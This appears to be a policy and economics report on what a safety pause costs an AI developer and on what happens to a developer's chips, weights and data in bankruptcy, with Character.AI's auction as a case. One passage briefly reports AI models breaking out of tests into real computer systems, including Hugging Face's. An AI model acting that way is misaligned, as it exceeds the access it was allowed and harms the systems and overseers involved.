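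Compute was scarce in late 2026. Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so it could use idle training chips to serve more customers. At the average rate in the example, serving customers with a little over a fifth of the SpaceX chips would bring in enough to cover the whole cost of stopping the run. But to recover the full cost, Anthropic would have to increase its monthly sales by $4.5 billion, or almost 80 percent, which it probably could not do quickly.

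Safety research could use only some of the chips. The Indian Express reports that in a sample week in July, Anthropic used 6 percent of its AI research computing for safety, so doubling that work would use only another 6 percent. Safety research also brings in no money, so its contribution to U depends on how much the developer values it.

If revenue falls, the developer gives up less profit by pausing, but its payments stay the same. If the new model would add only half as much revenue, stopping the training run in a glut would still cost $2.83 billion a month, only 11 percent less, and the developer would have less income to cover it.

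### How long the cash would last

A developer can survive a pause for this long:

**Months = cash ÷ (fixed payments + other costs − revenue)**

At the end of June 2026 Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, as thezvi quotes from the prospectus. The total, about $132 billion, was almost the same three months later. In November the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately. That would bring its cash to about $237 billion before fees. (The widely reported total of $107 billion raised includes about $2 billion for shares that the founders sold for themselves.)

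Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, or $5.8 billion a month. About $447.5 billion of its commitments fall due before December 2030, so the average then rises to about $10 billion a month. Its other costs, excluding non-cash items such as share-based pay, were roughly $1.5 billion a month in the third quarter. The table assumes that these costs stay constant, that revenue changes once and then stays flat, and that Anthropic raises no more money.

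| Revenue during the pause | Months with $132bn | Months with $237bn |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, at $5.7bn a month | 31 | 50 |
| A quarter lower | 25 | 40 |
| Half as much | 21 | 33 |
| None | 16 | 25 |

The fixed payments may leave out part of the SpaceX contract, because either side can end it early. Adding $3.1 billion a month to them would cut the last figure in the table from 25 months to 20. The table's estimates are pessimistic in other respects, since Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter.

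Anthropic could now afford a pause of several months even if it sold nothing. At the end of 2025 it had $20.3 billion, which would cover less than three months of today's bills.

A long pause could also delay the further investments that Amazon and Google have tied to targets, although neither company has announced how it would treat a pause.

### Why debt can favor a gamble

The owners of an indebted company may choose a gamble that lowers the company's total value, because they keep the gains while the lenders bear much of any loss. Jensen and Meckling (1976) described this problem in *Theory of the Firm*, and economists call it *risk-shifting*.

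Suppose Alder, the invented developer, owes its lenders 100 and has found a possible fault in a new model. It can pause to repair the model or release it immediately. An immediate release is equally likely to succeed or fail.

| | Pause and repair | Release: success | Release: failure | Release: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the business | 110 | 180 | 20 | 100 |
| Lenders receive | 100 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
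| Shareholders receive | 10 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

The business is worth more if Alder pauses, but its shareholders get 40 on average from releasing the model and only 10 from pausing. If Alder owed just 20, they would get 90 from pausing and 80 from releasing, so they would choose to pause.

Debt can also discourage spending on safety, for a reason that Myers (1977) explained in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*. Suppose Alder still owes 100, and its business is equally likely to be worth 140 or 60. Better security would cost the shareholders 15 and raise the lower value from 60 to 100. The spending is worthwhile because the average gain is 20, but the shareholders refuse to pay because all of that gain goes to the lenders. This problem is called *debt overhang*. The lenders could solve it by paying for the security themselves, if they understood the risk well enough.

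Take-or-pay contracts can have the same effects as loans, because the developer owes the money however badly its business does. But both effects are weak when default is unlikely. Rating agencies put Anthropic's bonds at BB+, one step below investment grade, but its shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price (The Tech Portal). Its shareholders would lose a great deal if a gamble failed. So the theory predicts little risk-shifting at Anthropic today, and much more at a developer that is running out of cash.

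### Why lenders favor caution, up to a point

A lender owed 100 receives 100 whether the business is worth 180 or 18,000. It gains nothing from extreme success but can lose a lot from failure. In the first example, Alder's lenders would get 100 from a pause and 60 on average from a release, so they would want Alder to pause.

But lenders are cautious only about losses that threaten repayment. Suppose Alder owes 50 instead, and a failed release would leave the business worth 60 and cause 200 in damage to hospitals through cyberattacks. The lenders would be repaid either way, so they would have no financial reason to object. The shareholders would get 70 on average from the release and 60 from a pause. Neither group would gain from a pause, although the release would cost the hospitals 100 on average.

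The hospitals could sue, and a court might make Alder pay. That risk would give Alder and its lenders more reason to be careful, but only for damages up to the value of the business. In a US bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular property are normally paid from it before accident victims are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes weakening developers' liability but does not think liability is enough by itself, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

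A lender may even oppose a pause. If Alder needed next month's sales to make a loan payment, its bank might prefer a risky release to a certain default. Amazon and Google are suppliers that also own shares in Anthropic. They would profit from its extreme success, so they have less financial reason than a bank to prefer caution.

### What developers have given up so far

Anthropic has recently made all three kinds of decision, though a government order forced its only withdrawal, in June. The clearest voluntary case is a training delay. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The company had moved the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines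 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay was at least six weeks, no safety incident had prompted it, and Anthropic would extend it if its safety work was not ready.

Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems and is moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also paused the general release of its newest frontier models.

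At the rates in the example, a six-week training delay would cost about $2 billion in a shortage and $4.8 billion in a glut. Anthropic has not published its own estimate. Either cost would be large compared with its adjusted operating profit, which was $2.5 billion in the third quarter, but small compared with its cash.

Anthropic also delayed a finished model, Claude Mythos, which it declared too dangerous for public release in April 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. Amodei later wrote that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This is the most specific public statement by a developer about the loss from a pause, and it gives that loss in time rather than dollars.

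Companies have to warn investors about such costs in their prospectuses. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic's prospectus says that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind competitors. An earlier draft said that new models drive Anthropic's revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete. The draft did not disclose what the company spends on safety research. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning after four models reached real computer systems during tests. OpenAI stopped some training earlier in the year after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

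No public bond or loan agreement is known to set terms for a safety pause at a developer, and no executive is known to have blamed debt or a take-or-pay contract for a decision not to pause. The claim that these contracts discourage pauses therefore rests on theory and on inference from the amounts involved. itbb makes this inference in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, arguing forcefully that Anthropic's compute contracts are premised on the company never stopping.

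The same essay describes how Anthropic weakened its safety policy. The first version, in 2023, implied that the company would pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Kaplan's reason concerns lost profit, not fixed payments. A pause by every developer would reduce L, because customers would have no newer model to switch to, but it would leave P unchanged. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that developers could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage, but acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

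Anthropic's later training delay is evidence against the strongest version of itbb's claim, since the company delayed the run on its own after signing most of its contracts. But it had plenty of cash and chips were scarce, the conditions in which the formula predicts that fixed payments matter least. It also kept selling new models, including two released in November. A delay by a heavily indebted developer during a chip glut would be a much better test.

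Investors' reaction is hard to interpret too. Anthropic's shares rose 7 or 8 percent on the morning it publicized the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

### Terms that would make a pause cheaper

A contract could let the developer postpone part of its payments during a *verified safety pause*, one that an independent evaluator has confirmed. Suppose Alder pays Birch, its cloud company, $350 million a year and may defer half of its payments for three months. It could then postpone paying about $44 million. If it paid this back a year later with 10 percent interest, the interest would be $4.4 million. Alder would be less likely to run out of cash, but the pause would cost slightly more in total.

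Birch also has debts. In the earlier example, its special-purpose company must pay $15 million in running costs and $52.5 million to its lender, Cedar, in each quarter of the first year. With only $44 million coming in, it would be about $24 million short. A reserve like the one in CoreWeave's loan would hold about $29 million, enough to cover the gap. But the company's coverage ratio would fall to 0.55, below the required 1.35, so a deferral clause would work only if Cedar agreed in advance not to treat the pause as a default.

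Other terms would reduce the cost itself or prevent a pause from setting off other problems:

| Term | What it does | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A right to rent out idle chips | Raises U | The developer makes a profit from resale while calling it a safety pause |
| A duty on the supplier to seek another customer | Raises U | The supplier gives the chips to a competitor and is slow to return them |
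| Later deadlines for investment targets | Protects future funding | The developer hides ordinary delays |
| A waiver of financial covenants for a fixed period | Prevents a default | A failing developer gains time while the lenders' losses grow |
| A cash reserve for three months of payments | Keeps suppliers paid | The developer spends it on something else, unless an outside party holds it |

The most obvious abuse of payment deferral is for a developer to rent too many chips, find that demand is weak, and call its cutback a safety measure. Charging interest on deferred payments above the developer's normal borrowing rate would make deferral a poor source of ordinary finance, although a very high rate would also discourage genuine pauses. Limits on how long and how often the developer can defer payments would help too.

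Verification is harder, because outsiders normally can't see when a developer planned to start training or when it actually starts. Tech Trenches makes this objection to Anthropic's delay, where Anthropic is the only source for both dates. A developer that wanted deferral rights could register each large training run with an evaluator in advance, giving the planned start date and the chips needed. The evaluator would then check that the developer had a specific safety concern and had not moved the run to another supplier.

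The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to do this, but if billions of dollars in payments depended on their decision, the developer would press them to approve a pause and the supplier would press them to refuse. The contract should therefore bar both companies from dismissing the evaluator during a pause. It should also let Alder stop its model first and seek approval for the deferral afterward, so that a dispute over money does not keep a dangerous model running.

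## Working through a developer's default

A developer that stops paying its debts can lose control of its cash within days, and it may take months to find out who will own its model. In the US, most companies that hope to survive or be sold as a working business file under *Chapter 11* of the Bankruptcy Code. Their managers usually stay in charge, under a judge's supervision. Under *Chapter 7*, a trustee replaces the managers and sells the company's remaining assets.

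Suppose Alder, the invented developer, rents 20,000 chips from Birch for $350 million a year, with four years left on the contract. The chips belong to Birch Chips, the special-purpose company that borrowed from Cedar to buy them. Juniper, a bank, has lent Alder $200 million, secured by Alder's weights, bank accounts and nearly everything else it owns. Alder trains on Dogwood's news archive, has licensed Hazel to run its model, and stores its users' conversations. It has $30 million in cash and spends $25 million a month more than it earns.

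### From the missed payment to the filing

On day 1 Alder misses a $5 million interest payment. Loan agreements usually allow a few days to pay late interest, called the *grace period*, so for now Alder decides what to do. It could pay, ask Juniper for new terms or look for investors.

If Alder still hasn't paid when the grace period ends on day 6, it is in default, and Juniper, the bank, can waive the default, demand the whole loan back or take control of Alder's accounts. Taking the accounts is fastest because it needs no buyer and often no court. Alder then can't pay its engineers or Birch, and Birch may suspend service to Alder.

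Something similar happened to Builder.ai, a British company that sold AI-assisted app development and had once been worth about $1.5 billion. Viola Credit, an Israeli lender, lent it $50 million in 2024. By 20 May 2025 Viola had seized $37 million from Builder.ai's accounts and left $5 million, according to the chief executive, Manpreet Ratia, in Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). Ratia gave no clear reason, but unnamed people quoted by The Edge Singapore said one reason was that Builder.ai had told the lenders to expect $220 million of sales for 2024 and later lowered the figure to about $50 million. Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025) reports that the company's US Chapter 7 filing is dated 2 June.

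Ratia also told staff that Builder.ai owed Amazon $85 million and Microsoft $30 million, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Stack's *Chief Wizard's unicorn AI startup collapses completely*. Before the seizure, the company had about $42 million in cash and owed $115 million to those two suppliers alone. It had started March with $7 million, Ratia had added $75 million from shareholders, and about $40 million of the total had since been spent. The company would probably have failed even without the seizure, but with only $5 million left it could hardly pay for an orderly sale.

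If Builder.ai had filed for bankruptcy first, US law would have barred Viola from taking the money without a judge's permission. A trustee can sometimes recover payments made in the 90 days before a filing, but usually not from a lender that had a valid claim on the account.

### What the filing stops

Alder files for Chapter 11 on day 7, before Juniper has taken anything. The filing immediately triggers an *automatic stay*, which bars creditors from collecting old debts, seizing Alder's property or ending its contracts unless the judge allows it. Juniper therefore can't take the weights, and Birch, which is owed two months' rent of $58 million, can't cut Alder off to force payment. Alder must still pay for the computing it uses after the filing. Most clauses that would end a contract because one side is bankrupt also have no effect.

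The stay does not prevent a government from enforcing safety laws, so an authority could still order Alder to withdraw a dangerous model. Birch's position is less clear. If Birch suspended the model because it was attacking other customers, Birch would not be collecting a debt, but it would be wise to ask the judge first if there was time.

Juniper keeps a good deal of influence through money. Alder may spend the cash in its accounts only if Juniper agrees or the judge finds that Juniper has enough other protection. A two-month sale process would use $50 million, which is $20 million more than Alder has. Juniper might lend the difference on condition that Alder follows a weekly budget and finds a buyer by day 70. Juniper could then affect how many security and safety staff Alder keeps, even though it can't touch the model. Another lender might hesitate, because Chafetz and colleagues warn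 that AI companies with unclear ownership of their assets may struggle to finance a bankruptcy at all.

Under English law since 2020, most suppliers can't end a contract because their customer has entered insolvency proceedings or because of a breach before then, and they can't refuse to continue until old bills are paid. They must keep supplying as long as the *administrator*, the insolvency specialist who runs the company, pays for new supplies, though a court can release a supplier that would suffer hardship. A supplier with a right to leave on 90 days' notice for any reason, like the one in SpaceX's contract with Anthropic, could probably still use it in England, whereas an American supplier would normally need the judge's permission.

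In England, a lender with a claim on substantially all of a company's property can also usually choose the administrator, so Juniper might pick the person who decides what happens to Alder's model.

### Which contracts survive

Alder may keep or reject most contracts that both sides still have to perform. To keep Birch's, it must pay the $58 million of old rent and show that it, or whoever takes over the contract, can make future payments. If it rejects the contract, Birch gets a claim for damages. If Birch could then rent the chips to someone else for only $1.20 an hour instead of $2, it would lose $560 million over the four years. It would probably collect little of that from Alder, because Juniper is paid first. Bankruptcy can therefore release a developer from a take-or-pay contract that it could not otherwise escape.

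If chips were scarce and cost $2.50 an hour, Alder's contract would save a buyer $350 million over the four years. Alder could then sell the contract, usually even if it forbids transfers, and Birch might have to serve a company it would have turned away. An English administrator would generally need Birch's consent to transfer the contract.

Licenses follow stricter rules. Courts generally treat a non-exclusive copyright license as personal, so Alder can't transfer its license to Dogwood's archive to a buyer unless Dogwood agrees. As Chafetz and colleagues explain, courts disagree on whether a bankrupt company can even keep such a license for itself. In Delaware, where many large companies file, and in California and other western states, it can't if the law would prevent a transfer. In most of New England it can, as long as the licensor still gets what it bargained for.

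Hazel has more protection because Alder grants its license. If Alder rejects the license, Hazel can keep using the model for the rest of the term, as long as it keeps paying royalties. But Hazel can't make Alder or the buyer send updates, so it might run the model for years without safety fixes. A clause that lets Alder order a withdrawal is also of little use if Alder no longer has anyone to give the order.

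### A sale that splits the chips from the model

In a *section 363 sale* under the Bankruptcy Code, a company usually picks an opening bidder, or *stalking horse*, whose offer sets a minimum price. Others may then bid at an auction, and the judge decides whether to approve the result. The judge mainly considers whether the managers had a sound business reason, ran a fair process and found a buyer acting in good faith. The buyer normally takes the assets "free and clear" of earlier debts and claims. The price of AI assets is likely to depend on what the company owns and what a buyer may do with it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026).

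Juniper can also bid the debt that Alder owes it instead of cash, so it could end up owning a model that it has no staff to run. In another case, a lender's opening bid for the assets of Wiser Solutions included $90 million of debt, according to Bondoro's *Wiser Solutions*.

Birch Chips is not part of Alder's bankruptcy, so the automatic stay doesn't protect its chips. If Alder rejects its contract, Birch can't pay rent to Birch Chips, and Cedar can seize and sell the chips while Alder is still looking for a buyer for its weights. Special-purpose companies often need the vote of an independent director to file for bankruptcy, which makes them less likely to file. Even if Alder wanted to keep its contract, it might lose the chips unless Cedar had promised in writing to leave a paying customer in place.

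| Asset | Who decides | One possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cedar, once Birch Chips defaults | Maple, another cloud company, buys them |
| Weights | Alder, with the judge's approval | A software company pays $120 million, which goes to Juniper |
| Users' conversations | Alder and the judge, after a privacy review | Adults' records go to the software company |
| News archive | Dogwood | Dogwood refuses, so the buyer can't use it |
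| Hazel's copy of the model | Hazel | Hazel keeps running it |
| Researchers | The researchers | They join a competitor |

The software company now owns a model but has no chips to run it on, and must rent some from Maple or another cloud company.

### Character.AI's auction

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal costs and the price of computing power and staff, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Families had sued it over the suicides of two children.

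Disney had already hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is nine times what it offered for the technology. Disney also insisted on buying the technology through bankruptcy because of Character.AI's legal risks and shrinking cash, as Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* reports.

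The company announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* adds the cash price and identifies the buyer's backer.

| | App and business | Technology license |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave | Disney |
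| Price | $24.7 million in cash, or over $32 million with other benefits | $20 million |
| What the buyer gets | Brand, apps, AI models, and adults' accounts and chats | A permanent, non-exclusive license and certain legal claims |
| What stays out | Accounts and data of users under 18 | The app and users' data |

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had objected on 20 November, when the plan still covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. They argued that Character.AI had promised not to sell personal information, and that federal law requires a bankrupt company to follow state law in managing its property (Athrappully, 2026, *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*).

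Character.AI replies that the data is moving with a service that will continue, not going to a data broker. Its privacy policy supports both sides. The policy allowed the company to disclose information in a sale of its assets, but the company told users in a separate notice that it did not sell personal information for money. Because of this ambiguity, the judge ordered the appointment of a *consumer privacy ombudsman*, an independent reviewer, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). But he gave the ombudsman a narrower role than the states wanted, according to Sullivan's *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (2026).

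The states have won their request to keep minors' accounts from going to the buyer. They had also asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive chats. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model learned from them. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains on users' conversations, and its models are part of the sale. It also told the proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from, so an examiner may be able to check which models are affected.

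In the latest reported decision, on 24 November, the judge said he would approve Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder after a court filing revealed its backer (Russ, 2026, *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*). He has not yet approved either sale. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, but on 3 December the attorneys general and the ombudsman asked him to postpone it for a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

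A recent precedent favors the company. In June 2025 another bankruptcy court approved the sale of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company with about 13 million customers. California asked the court to suspend the sale for its residents, but the judge found that the state had not shown irreparable harm, according to White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update* (2025). The comparison is limited because the buyer in that case was a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, while Smirks and Pangs was one day old when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder.

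### Who looks after the model

While Alder is in Chapter 11, its managers remain responsible for securing the weights and monitoring the model, with whatever staff and budget they have left. In Chapter 7, this duty passes to the trustee, who is often a lawyer or an accountant and may not know how many copies exist. Employee departures can make this work harder. The people keeping Character.AI's service running now work for Disney, under an agreement meant to let Character.AI "safely operate" for a limited time, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026).

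Who answers for harm depends largely on when it happens:

- **Before the filing:** victims have an ordinary claim against Alder, behind Juniper's.
- **During the bankruptcy:** harm caused by running the business usually counts as a cost of the case, which Alder must pay before its ordinary debts, if it has any money.
- **After the sale:** the buyer answers for how it runs the model, but usually not for earlier harm.

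Managers, employees and investors may try to get releases from liability as part of a sale. Realtid reports that the judge in Character.AI's case did not approve the releases that Disney and its new employees had negotiated, but that the court could consider them separately later.

A buyer must obey the laws that apply to anyone running such a service, but it does not automatically have to keep safeguards that the seller adopted voluntarily. Alaska's acting attorney general warned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's limits on minors' access, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states had set nine conditions for anyone who took over the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard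 sale contract included none of them.

Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain high safety standards, and the judge could make that promise enforceable by writing it into the order that approves the sale. This needs to happen before the sale closes, because an appeal can rarely undo a completed sale to a buyer that acted in good faith.

### What better protection would cost

Alder could set aside money in advance. Ten security and safety specialists at $1 million a year each, plus 32 chips for testing the model, would cost about $2.6 million for three months. Keeping all 20,000 chips running for customers would cost $88 million over the same period. If Alder borrows at 10 percent and earns 4 percent on the reserve, holding $2.6 million would cost it about $160,000 a year, and holding $88 million would cost about $5 million. An outside trustee should hold the money, and Juniper should agree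 in advance not to claim it. Otherwise a lender could take the reserve, as Viola took Builder.ai's cash.

A struggling company may not realistically be able to hold a reserve large enough to keep its service running. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of 2026, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* (2026). Three months at that rate would cost $28 million, more than the cash now offered for the whole business.

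An *independent custodian* could hold a backup decryption key and a list of every copy of the weights, and take over monitoring if Alder's staff left. 23andMe proposed something similar for its customers' data. Its independent representative would have reviewed the company's security, assessed the bidders' systems and reported to the court (Bauer 2025, *23andMe Bankruptcy Update*). Alder would have to pay a retainer even in years when nothing went wrong, and there would be one more place from which the key could be stolen. The custodian should have the key from the start, because a clause that handed it over only when Alder went bankrupt might be unenforceable.

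The law could require a regulator to approve the buyer. The US government can already block foreign buyers on national security grounds, but no general rule requires an American buyer to prove that it can run a model safely. This requirement would exclude some bidders. In the earlier example, the best offer for Alder's weights fell from $120 million to $90 million when only suitable buyers could bid. If the review also took an extra month, Alder would need another $25 million to stay open. Lenders would bear most of this cost, and would probably charge more for future loans. A regulator could reduce the delay by approving likely buyers before the auction.

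*Special administration* goes further by adding a public duty to bankruptcy, which is ordinarily run mainly for creditors. In Britain, a special administrator can take over a failed energy or water company and keep customers supplied. In the US, a government agency takes over failed banks, often over a weekend, and usually sells them to healthier ones. An administrator for an AI developer could have a duty to keep the weights secure and the model monitored, and the power to order cloud companies and licensees to stop running dangerous copies.

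The public might have to pay to keep a defaulting developer running. The British government lent billions of pounds to keep Bulb, an energy supplier that failed in 2021, running until a competitor took it over. A large AI developer could need much more. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months, so three months of its fixed payments would come to about $17 billion before counting any revenue. Like a chipmaker's guarantee, the prospect of a rescue would also make lenders less careful.

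A narrower duty, to secure the weights and then sell or shut down the service, would cost far less. It would suit most small developers, whose customers can switch to another model. Keeping the service running at public expense would be easier to justify if hospitals or power companies depended on a model they could not quickly replace.
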